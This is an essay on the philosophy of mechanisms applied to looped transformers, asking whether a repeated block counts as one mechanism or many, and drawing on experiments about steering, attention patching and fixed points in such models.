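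Philosophers also disagree about whether the boundaries of mechanisms are real. William Bechtel argues that scientists impose them on nature. Kaiser replies that this seems to leave a world of loose entities and activities with no mechanisms in it. She describes a milder realism, in which researchers choose the phenomenon but the boundary is then a matter of fact. A realist of this kind would say that anyone who asks what one pass of the loop changes has selected the second row. Bechtel's view would make all the rows equally legitimate, though the columns would still differ.

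### Two layers in two orders

The order in which a model repeats its layers also affects what counts as the repeated unit. For example, a model with two layers, A and B, can run each layer twice as either ABAB or AABB, with the same parameters and the same number of evaluations in both cases.

Suppose a toy block consists of layer A, which doubles its input, followed by layer B, which adds 1. Starting from 1, ABAB produces 2, 3, 6 and 7, while AABB produces 2, 4, 5 and 6. The results differ even though each layer operates twice in both cases.

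In ABAB, A passes its output to B, and B passes its output back to A. The pair operates twice, and neither layer works directly on its own output. In AABB, each layer works on its own output and A passes its output to B only once, so the pair does not operate twice. Because organisation is part of what makes up a mechanism, ABAB repeats one mechanism whose parts are the two layers, while AABB repeats one single-layer mechanism and then another.

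In ABAB, the repeated pair is AB and not BA because BA occurs only once, in the middle. In a longer loop such as ABABAB, BA occurs twice, and the best reason to prefer AB is that repeating it covers the whole sequence. The starting point of the cycle may therefore be partly a convention, but the grouping is not, because no shift of the boundary can turn AABB into a repeated pair.

The order also affects how well models learn. Ekbote and colleagues found that in models with 100 or 200 million parameters, repeating each layer separately could compete with looping the whole stack, as long as each layer ran only twice. The advantage of looping the whole stack became clearer in larger models and with more training data. Because each model learned its weights in only one order, these results don't show what one trained pair of layers would do in both orders, although the toy example proves that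 the order can matter.

The same choice arises inside a layer, where A could stand for attention and B for the feedforward network. Repeating a whole layer alternates between them, as in ABAB. Ekbote and colleagues also tried running all the attention steps before all the feedforward steps, as in AABB, and the predictions became sharply worse as the number of repetitions grew. This is some evidence for treating attention and the feedforward network as one unit. But it doesn't provide the general rule that Franklin-Hall is looking for, because a unit that works well in training may not be a good one for explanation.

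Finally, the order can affect what physically persists. In AABB, a chip may be able to keep A's weights close to its circuits for both operations. In ABAB, B comes in between, so the chip may have to fetch A's weights again. Ekbote and colleagues raise this as a point about speed, without assuming that either order is always faster, but it also matters for the systems account. If the chip makes a new working copy of A's weights for each operation, the copy that persists is the one in main memory. A defender of the account then has to count that copy as part of the mechanism, even though the circuits never multiply by it directly.

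## Mechanisms as processes that happen once

On the systems account, a heart is one mechanism however often it beats. Other philosophers think of a mechanism as something that occurs, like a football match, which suggests that each beat is a new mechanism even though the heart is the same. Their examples are neurons, muscles and baseballs rather than neural networks, so the implications for a looped transformer depend on how one applies their accounts to it.

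### Processes and interactions

Wesley Salmon's work in the 1980s brought mechanisms into current debates about causation. He held that mechanisms consist of processes and interactions. A process is the path of an object through space and time, such as a ball in flight. An interaction occurs where two paths cross and the objects are lastingly changed. Glennan (2011), in *Singular and General Causal Relations*, gives the example of Gretchen, who throws a baseball through a window. The throw is an interaction between her arm and the ball, the flight is a process, and the impact is an interaction between the ball and the window. Each happens at a particular place and time, and Gretchen can break this window even if nobody has ever broken one before. Phil Dowe later made the account more exact by requiring that interacting objects exchange a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge.

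A chip that runs a looped transformer contains paths of this kind. Suppose it runs the toy block F(h) = 2h + 1 and keeps the stored 2 in one memory cell. The cell and the electrical signal that carries the hidden state each have a path through time. These paths meet, perhaps by way of other circuits, each time the chip doubles the hidden state, so they meet eight times over eight passes. In the copied layers, the signal meets eight different cells, once each. Someone who accepts Salmon's account can therefore tell the two networks apart by their pattern of paths, even though both have the same number of interactions.

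It is harder to tell from Salmon's account which interactions matter. Glennan discusses an objection by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock about a pool player who chalks a cue, then strikes one ball, which knocks another into a pocket. A little chalk may pass from the cue to the first ball and then to the second along with the momentum. Only the momentum sinks the second ball, but the account gives no reason to leave the chalk out of the explanation. Heat in a chip raises the same difficulty. Each pass warms the circuits slightly, and some of that heat remains during the next pass, but it does not affect the model's output.

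### From start to finish

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) allow that Salmon's analysis may be enough for some basic interactions in physics, but they object that it doesn't describe the kinds of production that biologists study. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce changes from start conditions to finish conditions. Entities are things such as molecules, and activities are what those things do, such as binding, turning and pushing. Machamer and his colleagues consider both essential, and point out that something penicillin does, rather than penicillin as such, cures pneumonia.

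One of Machamer and colleagues' examples is the mechanism that raises a nerve cell's voltage. At the start, sodium is more concentrated outside the cell than inside, and a channel in the membrane is closed. A spreading electrical change repels a corkscrew-shaped part of the channel, which turns and opens a pore. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage, and the mechanism ends there. Machamer and colleagues stress that most of what is in place at the start, including the channel's shape and charges, is part of the mechanism and not an input to it. By that standard, a block's weights are part of whatever mechanism a pass involves, even though the pass doesn't change them.

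They also distinguish mechanisms by their entities and activities, their start and finish conditions, and their functional roles. Activities differ in where and when they happen, among other things. We can apply these criteria to the first two passes of the toy loop.

| Criterion | Pass 1 | Pass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | The doubler and the adder | The same doubler and adder |
| Activities | Doubling 1, then adding 1 | Doubling 3, then adding 1, at a later time |
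| Start condition | A hidden state of 1 | A hidden state of 3 |
| Finish condition | A hidden state of 3 | A hidden state of 7 |
| Role | Supplies pass 2 | Supplies pass 3, or the output if the loop stops there |

The two passes share only their entities, so they are distinct token mechanisms. In a real block, the activations and attention proportions also differ between passes. In the copied layers, the entities differ as well, but a run of eight passes still contains eight mechanisms.

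This assumes that the mechanism finishes when the pass does. Machamer and colleagues describe the finish as a privileged endpoint, such as the last stage of what researchers regard as a single process, and they allow a mechanism's stages to form a cycle. One could therefore treat the whole run as a single mechanism that contains a cycle. Bechtel and Abrahamsen objected that cyclical mechanisms, such as the body's daily clock, often have no clear start or finish, as Andersen reports in *A field guide to mechanisms*. A looped transformer is an easier case because the program fixes where the run and each pass begin and end. The loop and the copied layers give the same count whether one counts runs or passes.

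The word "regularly" in the definition can apply to a single pass, even if no other pass ever starts from the same hidden state. Machamer and colleagues explain that mechanisms work in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading this as a claim about what would happen: if all the conditions were the same, the mechanism would probably produce the same phenomenon. Machamer and colleagues call an abstract description of a type of mechanism a "schema". The formula 2h + 1 is rather like a schema, and each of the eight passes, in either network, is an instance of it.

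### Singular causes

Several philosophers of mechanisms hold that causation is fundamentally singular. Glennan gives the example of butter he melted in his kitchen. A generalist says that the heat melted the butter because of a law that heated butter melts. A singularist says that the heat melted this particular butter, and that the general statement is true because the same thing happens in case after case.

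The singularist view owes much to Elizabeth Anscombe. She argued that if one thing comes from another, it doesn't follow that similar things always come from similar sources. If they do, that is an additional fact. Jim Bogen and Peter Machamer rely on this argument when they claim that an activity is productive in a particular case regardless of what happens in others. Bogen accepts that a mechanism may work only once, as when a historian describes the mechanism that led to the First World War.

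Glennan agrees that production is a fact about the particular case, but complains that Anscombe, Bogen and Machamer explain it only with synonyms for "cause", such as "produce" and "derive from". He answers that a mechanism connects the cause to the effect. He argues that mechanisms are particulars: structured collections of parts that occupy a region of space and interact over a definite period. Generalisations describe what mechanisms do but do not govern it.

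Singularism implies that whether the third pass of a looped transformer produced h(4) from h(3) depends on what happened during that pass, not on later passes or other runs. The same is true of the third block in the copied layers.

"Singular" means particular, and a particular can last for years, so singularism alone doesn't make every pass a new mechanism. Glennan describes his own body as a mechanism that responds to coffee on many occasions, and other people's bodies as distinct mechanisms of the same type. The loop resembles one person who drinks eight cups, whereas the copied layers resemble eight people who drink one cup each. Glennan can consistently be a singularist about causes and treat mechanisms as lasting systems. Counting the loop's eight passes as eight mechanisms requires the further premise that a mechanism is an occurrence.

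### What a mechanism explains

Kaiser and Krickel argue for that addition in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena* (2016). Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, so they ask what kind of thing a phenomenon is. They consider only cases where the mechanism makes up the phenomenon, as sliding protein filaments make up a muscle's contraction, not cases where it merely causes the phenomenon.

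They consider five answers, using examples from biology. For the toy block, whose second pass maps 3 to 7, the answers give these counts of particular phenomena.

| What a phenomenon is | Example from the toy block | Eight passes of the loop | Eight copied blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input and an output | The states 3 and 7 | 8 | 8 |
| An end state | The state 7 | 8 | 8 |
| A disposition, or capacity | The block's capacity to turn any h into 2h + 1 | 1 | 8 |
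| A behaviour alone | Doubling and adding 1 | 8 | 8 |
| An object taking part in an occurrence | The block turning 3 into 7 | 8 | 8 |

The two networks differ in their number of mechanisms only if the phenomenon a mechanism explains is a capacity. The loop's block has one capacity, which it keeps throughout the run, while each copied block has its own. Someone who wants to count one mechanism in the loop and eight in the copied layers therefore has a reason to say that mechanisms explain capacities.

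Kaiser and Krickel reject this option. To explain why a glass is fragile, one cites further dispositions, such as chemical bonds that would break easily. But on the conception they adopt, a mechanism consists of things that actually happen. An explanation that cites bonds actually breaking explains why the glass breaks, not why it is fragile. They grant that biologists sometimes explain dispositions, but deny that these explanations are constitutive mechanistic explanations.

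Kaiser and Krickel also object to the other accounts of what a phenomenon is. If it were an input and an output, the mechanism would come between them and cause the output without making up the phenomenon. The same problem arises if the phenomenon is an end state that follows the mechanism. A behaviour without an object has no spatial parts, so the mechanism's components could not be parts of it. They conclude that a phenomenon is an object taking part in an occurrence (an event, process or state), such as a muscle fibre contracting. They hold that phenomena are primarily tokens, like the firing of a particular neuron in Peter's brain, and that general statements about a type of phenomenon depend on its tokens.

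They draw a similar conclusion about mechanisms. Because a mechanism consists of objects together with what those objects do, it takes time and has temporal parts, so it is an occurrence too. On their view, even a beating heart is not itself a mechanism, though people loosely call it one. It is also a mistake to say that a mechanism behaves in some way, since the muscle fibre is what contracts, not the mechanism of contraction. Applied to the loop, this view makes "one mechanism acts eight times" a confused sentence, because the block is what acts eight times, and there is a mechanism each time it does.

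These mechanisms are separate because they happen at different times. Kaiser and Krickel require a component's activity to happen during the phenomenon it helps to explain. An ion channel that opens now can contribute to the current nerve impulse, but cannot be a component of one two days later. By the same rule, a multiplication on the third pass is not a component of the mechanism for the fifth, even if both passes use the same weight.

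The weight's constant value is hard to place. Kaiser and Krickel allow states to be components, and a weight's having the value 2 is a state, but it lasts through all eight passes and so doesn't fall within any one of them. One could divide it into eight stretches, one for each pass. The passes would then share the weight itself, but nothing that happens in one would be part of another.

A defender of the systems account can reject the premise that mechanisms consist of both objects and occurrences. Kaiser and Krickel adopt this premise and work out what follows from it. Their argument shows what someone who accepts the premise should say about the loop, but it gives someone who rejects it little reason to change their mind. The case for capacities also seems stronger for a looped block than for a muscle, because engineers often want to know what a block would do to any hidden state, including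 ones it has never received, which is a question about a capacity.

### Why the passes are alike

Saying that both networks contain eight similar processes seems to miss what is special about a loop, because it leaves out why the processes are similar. In the looped network, every pass uses the same weights, while the copied blocks have eight separate sets of weights that match.

The omission would matter in practice. Andersen argues that mechanisms are useful in science mainly because they recur, which lets one explanation cover many occurrences and lets researchers repeat their experiments. *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms* (2022) similarly argues that mechanisms can't support predictions and interventions if their definition doesn't mention regularity at all. For example, editing one stored number changes every pass of the loop but only one of the copied blocks.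 If each pass is simply its own mechanism, it is hard to see how anyone could predict that difference.

Singularists face a more general version of this problem. If no laws govern what happens, the order in nature seems to have no explanation. Glennan replies that events can fit a pattern without happening because of it, and that a "higgledy-piggledy world", in which causes determine their effects but never in a regular way, is at least possible. That reply may be acceptable for fundamental physics, but it would be a poor one for a looped transformer, because we already know why its passes are alike.

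A better answer for someone who counts eight mechanisms is that distinct tokens can have a common cause. Two photographs printed from one negative look the same because of the negative, but they are two prints, and one can survive after the other is destroyed. Likewise, the loop's passes can be similar because they share one parameter set and still be eight processes. The process accounts allow this. Machamer and colleagues include entities in their mechanisms, so they can say that the same entities are present in all eight. In Salmon's terms, the path of one memory cell runs through all the passes. The objection therefore succeeds only against someone who counts the processes without saying what takes part in them.

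The photographs are a closer match for the copied layers. Once a print exists, it no longer depends on the negative, and a new scratch on the negative leaves it unchanged. Similarly, if engineers made the eight blocks by copying one trained block, the blocks are alike because of a single cause, but that cause no longer affects them. A pass of the loop is more like the image that a projector throws from a slide. The slide has to be there at every showing, and a scratch on it appears in every later one. Eight showings of a slide are still eight events, so the reply still holds. But when the eight blocks are copies of one block, both networks have a common cause, and they differ because the loop's cause still acts during each pass.

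The reply shows that passes with a shared cause needn't count as one mechanism, but it doesn't show that eight is the right number. A slide is not part of the image on the wall, whereas the weights, on the account of Machamer and colleagues, are part of the mechanism of every pass. The passes therefore overlap. Things that overlap can still be distinct, as two football matches are when they use the same pitch and ball. But the passes in the loop share every lasting part, so a person who identifies mechanisms by their lasting parts will still count one.

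### One entity in many activities

Combining the two approaches might seem to settle the matter. Machamer and colleagues count both entities and activities as parts of a mechanism, so they can say that one entity takes part in all eight of the loop's activities.

Describing the loop as one device with eight episodes does not settle the disagreement over how many mechanisms it has. The loop has eight if a mechanism consists of an entity together with an activity, since each new activity then makes a new mechanism, but only one if a mechanism is the entity alone.

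A better guide may be the question being asked. Andersen observes that scientists often leave it unclear whether they mean a type of mechanism or a token, such as calcium channels in general or one particular channel, and that the general type provides the explanation even in individual cases. The type of process and its starting state are enough to explain how the fifth pass turned h(5) into h(6), and the same explanation applies to the fifth copied block. Explaining why one edit changes all eight passes requires mentioning the entity they share. Philosophers who identify the mechanism with the process that happens can give both explanations, as long as they include that entity.

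One form of the combined view identifies a mechanism's parts by what they contribute to the phenomenon, so that activities come first and parts second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers take this approach. Under this approach, a block that did one job on early passes and another on late ones might count as two parts, even though its weights were the same. To decide whether the same part is involved in all eight passes, we would then need to know what trained blocks do on each pass, as well as how the model is defined.

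## Whether the same parameters perform the same operation on every pass

A looped block may do something quite different from one pass to the next because the hidden state changes. If we classify mechanisms by what they do, eight passes could include two or three types of mechanism. Whether trained models behave this way is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence so far comes from small models that learned to follow paths through graphs.

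### Classing mechanisms by what they do

Two mechanisms can have the same parts and still be of different types, because the phenomenon a mechanism produces helps to identify it. Physiologists describe separate mechanisms for swallowing and speech, although the tongue and throat take part in both.

To say that a type of mechanism does something in general, one needs more than a single case. Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, argues that a complex system counts as a mechanism only if its behaviour as a whole is reasonably stable, and that this requires enough of its parts to behave stably too. He doesn't demand strict laws. In the cholera epidemic of 1854, there were only 71 deaths for every 10,000 houses supplied with sewage-polluted water. But houses with clean water had 5, so even this weak regularity was worth acting on. (Causal chains that happen only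 once fall outside his account.)

Leuridan concludes that mechanisms cannot replace laws of nature, as long as "law" covers such loose regularities. Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, reply that mechanistic sciences do use generalisations, but that this is uninteresting and his stronger claims lack support. Andersen (2011), in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities*, holds that mechanisms are an alternative to laws but not to regularities, which both kinds of explanation need. The dispute over the word "law" makes little difference to a looped block. Without randomness, the block always turns equal hidden states into equal results, which is a strict regularity. But successive passes rarely start from equal states, so a useful regularity has to link kinds of state to kinds of change.

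Krickel, in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, asks how regular the link between a mechanism and its phenomenon must be. The mechanism by which nerve cells release neurotransmitters fails more often than it succeeds, yet biologists rightly use it to explain the release. Any minimum success rate would be arbitrary, so Krickel compares alternatives instead. A type of mechanism explains a type of phenomenon if it meets at least one of two conditions:

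- The mechanism brings about this phenomenon more often than it brings about any other.
- This phenomenon comes about through this mechanism more often than through any other.

DNA damage explains cancer by the second condition. Most damaged cells never lead to cancer, but cancer comes about through damaged DNA.

Krickel also allows a mechanism to have several functions. In her example, cells normally copy their DNA once before dividing, but sometimes they copy parts of it again (re-replication). The same proteins take part in the same events, and only the surroundings are abnormal. She suggests that such a difference in context shows that one mechanism has two functions.

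She rejects the idea that mechanisms are of the same type whenever they produce the same phenomenon. If that were so, we could not say that vision has several mechanisms, even though insects and humans see with differently built eyes. She holds that the type also depends on a mechanism's parts, activities and organisation.

### What activations can show

The copied layers go through the same hidden states as the loop, so everything computed from those states is the same, including any attention data the model stores while generating text. In the looped model described in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), each pass stores its own attention data and reads only what the same pass stored at earlier positions, as each layer of an ordinary transformer does.

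Measurements of activations can therefore help to show whether two passes do the same kind of thing, but they can't distinguish one set of layers used twice from two identical copies. Wang and Reid, for example, estimated how small changes to Huginn's hidden state carry forward, separately for different passes. At matching points in the passes, their estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, where 1 would mean that they were the same apart from scale. Identical copies of the layers would have produced the same value. The similarity is good evidence that Huginn's passes respond alike on average, although an average over 1,000 prompts could hide differences on particular ones.

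Editing the weights distinguishes the two networks in trained models, as it did with the toy block. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to damage a small looped model on only the passes they chose, by altering the feedforward weights that mattered most on those passes. Because every pass used the altered weights, the damage grew from pass to pass and was no worse on the chosen passes than on the others.

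Passes can also perform the same operation with different weights. For example, an ordinary untied network, in which each layer has its own weights, might follow a path one step per layer. The number of parameter sets therefore doesn't determine the number of operations.

### One node, two nodes or none

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested whether each pass repeats the same computation. Each input listed the ten arrows of a ten-node graph, in which each node had one arrow leaving it and one arriving. It then gave a starting node and a number of steps, up to eight. If the arrows lead from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on, eight steps from node 0 end at node 8. The arrows differed from input to input, so the models had to look them up.

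Wu and colleagues trained twelve models that ran a two-layer block eight times and five that ran it six times. Training scored only the final answer, so the models could reach it in any way. Wu and colleagues applied the output layer after every pass to see which node the model would have answered if it had stopped there. They tested each model on eight-step questions about 512 new graphs, from every starting node, and recorded the answer's most common position along the path after each pass.

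| Models | Nodes advanced on each pass, from the second |
|---|---|
| Five of the twelve eight-pass models | 1 every time |
| Two other eight-pass models | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Another eight-pass model | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Three of the five six-pass models | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| Another six-pass model | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| The remaining six-pass model | 2, 8, 0, 7, 1 |

(The other four eight-pass models had less regular patterns or ties.)

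In five models, each pass seems to do the same thing. But in the model with the pattern 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, the same weights advance the answer two nodes at a time at first and later one at a time. Wu and colleagues conclude that sharing weights does not guarantee that every pass runs the same algorithm.

These readouts are indirect evidence, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They show what the output layer can decode, which may differ from what the block is doing. In the last row, an advance of 8 on a ten-node cycle could equally be a retreat of 2, so this model probably doesn't represent its progress in a form the output layer can read. A zero shows only that the decoded answer stays the same, and the block may still be computing.

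Other models are more uniform. Zhang and colleagues trained small looped models to combine a sequence of symbols and give the running result at every position. In the models that learned the task, each pass extended the run of correct results by a roughly constant number of positions. Models trained with one pass per symbol advanced one position per pass, and those trained with half as many passes advanced two. Across 23 models, the speed closely followed the minimum that training required. Because their outputs were scored at every position during training, these models may have had less freedom than those of Wu and colleagues.

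There is some indirect evidence that larger language models need to perform different operations on different passes. Ekbote and colleagues found that giving each pass its own small adapter barely helped models with two passes but clearly helped those with four or eight. This suggests that using identical weights limits a model more as passes are added, though the extra parameters might help for other reasons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, point out that if a 48-layer stack runs twice, its third layer acts at depths 3 and 51, which may require different operations. They offer this as a reason to repeat each layer before running the next, but they didn't measure whether the requirements differ.

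### Steering a frozen block

If the hidden state determines what a pass does, then changing the state should change the operation. Wu and colleagues tested this by inserting a small learned map, J, before a pass, while keeping the block F frozen:

h(t+1) = F(J(h(t))).

J rescales the numbers in each vector, adds a limited mixture of them and shifts the result. It treats each position in the input separately, so only the block can look up an arrow listed at another position.

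They used the six-pass model with the pattern 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and added a seventh pass after it had answered an eight-step question. They trained one map to make this pass advance the answer by one node and another to make it advance by two, both starting from the same hidden state. On new graphs, the seventh pass reached the intended node in 99.6% of cases with the first map and 98.2% with the second. Without a map, it advanced by one node in 48.2% of cases.

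The block probably helps work out the answer rather than just passing on one the map has already found. In a check on longer sequences, Wu and colleagues applied two maps in succession. Reading the answer after the second map but before the block gave the right node in only 0.66% of cases, compared with 78.9% after the block's pass.

### Where the attention heads look

Wu and colleagues then asked how the changed state redirects the block. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes an attention pattern, the proportions in which it draws information from other positions. The information available at each position is called its value. Each head mixes the values according to its pattern, so researchers can copy a pattern from one run into another while keeping the second run's values. This kind of copying is called patching.

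The first test used two runs on different graphs. For example, the first run is at node C, where an arrow leads to D. The second run is at node A, and its graph has arrows from A to B and from C to E. If a head's attention pattern determines which arrow it reads, copying the pattern from the first run into the second should make the head read the arrow from C to E, changing the answer from B to E. Copying the head's whole output should change the answer to D instead. When Wu and colleagues patched one head, copying the pattern gave E in 77.8% of cases, and copying the output gave D in 80.9%.

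They next swapped attention patterns between the one-node and two-node maps in three six-pass models, keeping the graph and the state before the maps the same. They chose these models because their readouts had advanced by both one and two nodes. Copying the two-node patterns into the one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The opposite swap raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The attention patterns therefore account for much of the difference between the two operations, but not all of it.

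Wu and colleagues also studied Ouro, using a puzzle in which ten people pass a letter around. They fine-tuned the model on questions with up to four steps, froze its weights, and then trained a map on questions with up to eight steps. Of 256 eight-step questions, Ouro answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. When they copied only the attention patterns of sixteen heads from the fourth pass of a run with the map into a run without it, Ouro answered 248 correctly. Copying the values instead, or patterns from the wrong pass, gave no correct answers.

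This result suggests that attention patterns also play a role in a real language model, but it doesn't reproduce the choice between one node and two. By the fourth pass, the steered run may already have followed most of the path, so its attention patterns could carry the location of the answer rather than select an operation. The result also comes from a single fine-tuned copy of Ouro.

### Operations learned in training

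The maps had thousands of trained parameters of their own, so they might have created operations that the block did not have before. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-pass models. The two models in each pair began with the same weights and saw the same data, but one was trained only to give the correct final answer, while the other was also trained to advance one node per pass. Wu and colleagues then froze the models and steered a ninth pass.

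| What training scored | Unsteered ninth pass | Steered to advance one node | Steered to advance two nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stays at the answer | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every pass | Advances one node | 100% | 13.2% |

The earlier training made a large difference. It should have made little if the maps could install any operation, so the result supports the view of Wu and colleagues that a map selects from what the block has already learned. But they tested only one kind of map, so a low score doesn't prove that the block can't perform the operation.

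The six-pass models fit the same explanation. In the three models whose readouts normally moved two nodes at a time, two successive two-node advances succeeded in 85% to 98% of cases, but two successive one-node advances succeeded in only 18% to 23%.

Steering also becomes less reliable with repetition. In the model with the pattern 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, using the one-node map twice gave the right node in 93.6% of cases. By the third use, accuracy had fallen to 56.3% for the one-node map and 23.6% for the two-node map. By the eighth, it was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten nodes. Maps trained for repeated use stayed accurate for longer. On eight-node graphs, their accuracy averaged 97.4% over passes 9 to 16, which their training had covered, but 35.1% over passes 17 to 32.

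Wu and colleagues suggest that long sequences need states that the block can continue to use. In Leuridan's terms, the steered block's regularity is strong but has limited stability, because it holds only under certain conditions. He would still allow it to support a claim about a mechanism if the claim is limited to those conditions.

### Several operations or several mechanisms

These models can be described as having a single mechanism with several operations, where the hidden state determines which one it performs. Krickel's conditions seem to support this description. If the mechanism in the model with the pattern 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 is taken to be the working of its block, then by her first condition the block explains one-node advances, which are more common than two-node ones. By her second, it also explains two-node advances, because nothing else in the model produces them. The block's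 working would then be one mechanism with two functions, and the state entering the block would be the context that distinguishes them.

However, the comparison with DNA copying is weaker than it looks, because the same proteins go through the same events in both normal and abnormal copying. In the block, the events differ between one-node and two-node passes because the heads draw information from different places. Krickel also says that by "mechanism" she means a causal sequence, not a machine-like structure. On that usage, the two kinds of pass are probably two types of mechanism, like swallowing and speech, because they are different sequences that use the same parts.

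The patching experiments support this second description. Swapping the patterns often changed the answer from one operation's result to the other's, so the patterns seem to be part of the organisation that makes up the mechanism rather than incidental detail.

Someone who thinks of a mechanism as a lasting system can accept all this and still count only one mechanism, just as a sewing machine that does both straight and zigzag stitches is one machine. The steering experiments don't favour either view, since both imply that changing the state will change the operation.

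They do affect the weaker claim that every pass is a token of one type. If tokens of one type must have the same activities and organisation, this claim is false of the model that advances by two nodes and then by one. It may be true of the models that advance steadily. The same conclusions apply to copied layers.

### Coarser and finer descriptions

A natural reply is that "advance along the path" is one operation, whether a pass covers one node or two. Scientists often use such broad descriptions. Krickel's example is "transcription", which leaves out many details and so covers many different sequences of events. She thinks the right level of detail depends partly on what one wants to explain and what one can investigate.

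Saying that each pass "advances by some number of nodes" excludes nothing on a ten-node cycle, because every node lies some number of steps ahead and even a pass that picked a node at random would fit. A better description is that each pass moves the answer closer to the requested node and holds it there once it arrives. This fits advances of 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 as well as 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, and it excludes the readouts that jump around the cycle.

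This version describes many normal runs, but not everything the block can do. Under steering, the same block carried the answer one or two nodes beyond the requested node. The broad description is enough to explain how the model normally reaches its answers, but a more detailed one is needed to predict what the block would do in any state, including states that arise only through intervention.

A block can compute the same function on every pass and still perform more than one operation. Suppose the hidden state holds two numbers, n and m. A block that adds m to n will add 1 when m is 1 and 2 when m is 2, but this is clearly a single operation with two inputs. A block that adds 1 to n when m is 1 and doubles n when m is 2 also computes a single function, but that function is only a list of two operations.

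Wu and colleagues found that models trained to advance one node per pass were hard to steer to two, and that models that normally moved two nodes were hard to steer through a pair of one-node advances. If the trained blocks were like the first toy, a model that could advance by one node should also be able to advance by two, since only m would change. One-node and two-node advances therefore look more like separately learned abilities than one ability with different values of m.

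The passes may also share an operation at a finer level. Swapping attention patterns while keeping the values fixed often switched the answer. This suggests that in both cases the heads look up an arrow and copy the node it points to, and that the passes differ partly in which arrow the heads read. If so, the passes are alike at the level of a single look-up, differ in how far they move the answer, and are alike again in bringing it closer to its destination. A coarser description therefore does not always make more passes count as the same.

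### A program in the data

A computer processor has fixed parts, but it may add two numbers on one step and compare them on the next, depending on instructions held in memory alongside the data. According to Wu and colleagues, Giannou and colleagues showed in 2023 that a looped transformer with fixed weights can likewise execute multi-step programs. Those weights were designed rather than trained, so the result doesn't show that training would produce such a model. Wu and colleagues describe trained models similarly, calling the block a "reusable executor" that the hidden state directs.

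One of their further experiments comes close to a stored program. The model learned 16 relations among 64 entities, each of which links every entity to exactly one entity, possibly itself. Each input gave a starting entity and a list of relations to apply in order. The weights held the relations, like a processor's instruction set, and the input held the program. Training scored the entity reached after each pass, so each pass had to apply the next relation on the list. On lists of up to three relations, the model was 99.9% accurate without steering. With a map between passes, it was equally accurate on lists of 4 to 16.

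In another experiment, they turned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, into a looped one by repeating its whole stack of 36 layers. After some further training, they froze the model and trained a single map for five tasks, including doubling a number and counting forward through the days of the week. When asked for five to eight repetitions, the steered model was right every time on four tasks and 48% of the time on the fifth. The operation varied between runs, but every step of the task within a run was the same.

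Comparing a looped transformer to a processor makes it easier to accept that one mechanism can perform several operations. A processor is still the same processor when the instruction changes, and at one level it does the same thing on every step, because it always fetches an instruction and carries it out. But people also explain a chess program and a calculator program separately, even when both run on the same chip, so the comparison could also fit several mechanisms that share parts.

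The comparison with a processor is also imperfect in two respects. A processor can carry out the same instruction billions of times, while the steered graph models' accuracy had fallen to chance after eight passes. A processor's designers also decide which instructions it has and where in memory each one is stored, whereas researchers have to discover a trained block's operations by experiment. Those operations can differ even between models that started from the same weights and saw the same data. As far as anyone knows, the hidden state has no separate place for an instruction, and J changes the vectors at every position.

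## Repeated stages, fixed points and idle passes

The models that switched between operations were mostly small networks trained on puzzles. In looped language models, successive passes look more alike. Each layer tends to attend to the same positions on every pass, and a pass often goes through stages that resemble a full run of an ordinary network. This is the best evidence that these models repeat an operation. But some of it is weaker than it looks, because passes are bound to resemble one another once the hidden state has nearly stopped changing.

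### Fixed points

A fixed point is a hidden state that the block returns unchanged. For example, a toy block might have two layers, A, which halves its input, and B, which adds 3. Starting from 0, the states after successive passes are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, approaching 6. The fixed point is 6, because halving 6 and then adding 3 gives 6 again. A block doesn't always approach its fixed point. The earlier toy block, F(h) = 2h + 1, has one at −1, but a run that starts from 1 moves away from it, through 3, 7 and 15.

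At the fixed point of the two-layer block, A still turns 6 into 3 and B turns 3 back into 6 on every pass. Blayney and colleagues prove that whenever a block returns its input unchanged, each layer inside it also gives the same output on every pass. The layers' outputs can differ from one another, in which case the state repeats the same sequence of values on each pass.

In the 128-pass runs of their four trained models, which used school mathematics problems, Blayney and colleagues measured how far each layer's output was from its output on the last pass. In Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae the distance shrank quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. Ouro is also the only one of the four without input injection, and this is probably part of the explanation. In randomly initialised networks, most designs settled with input injection and none did without it. (Ouro's way of rescaling its vectors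 was unstable even with injection.)

Even in the models that settle, a few text positions do something else, such as oscillating. In Huginn, these made up about 0.02% of positions, and a long opening prompt describing a persona raised this to 0.14%. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds for these counts by eye, so the exact figures matter less than their small size.

"Settled" can also mean different things. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, studied eight models and counted a position as settled if the state's last steps were less than a quarter as large as its first. By this standard, 93% to 96% of positions settled within six passes in the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, but only 10% to 19% did in the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which Blayney and colleagues found drifting. The change from one pass to the next can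 also become small without the state ever reaching a fixed point, as happened in Ouro.

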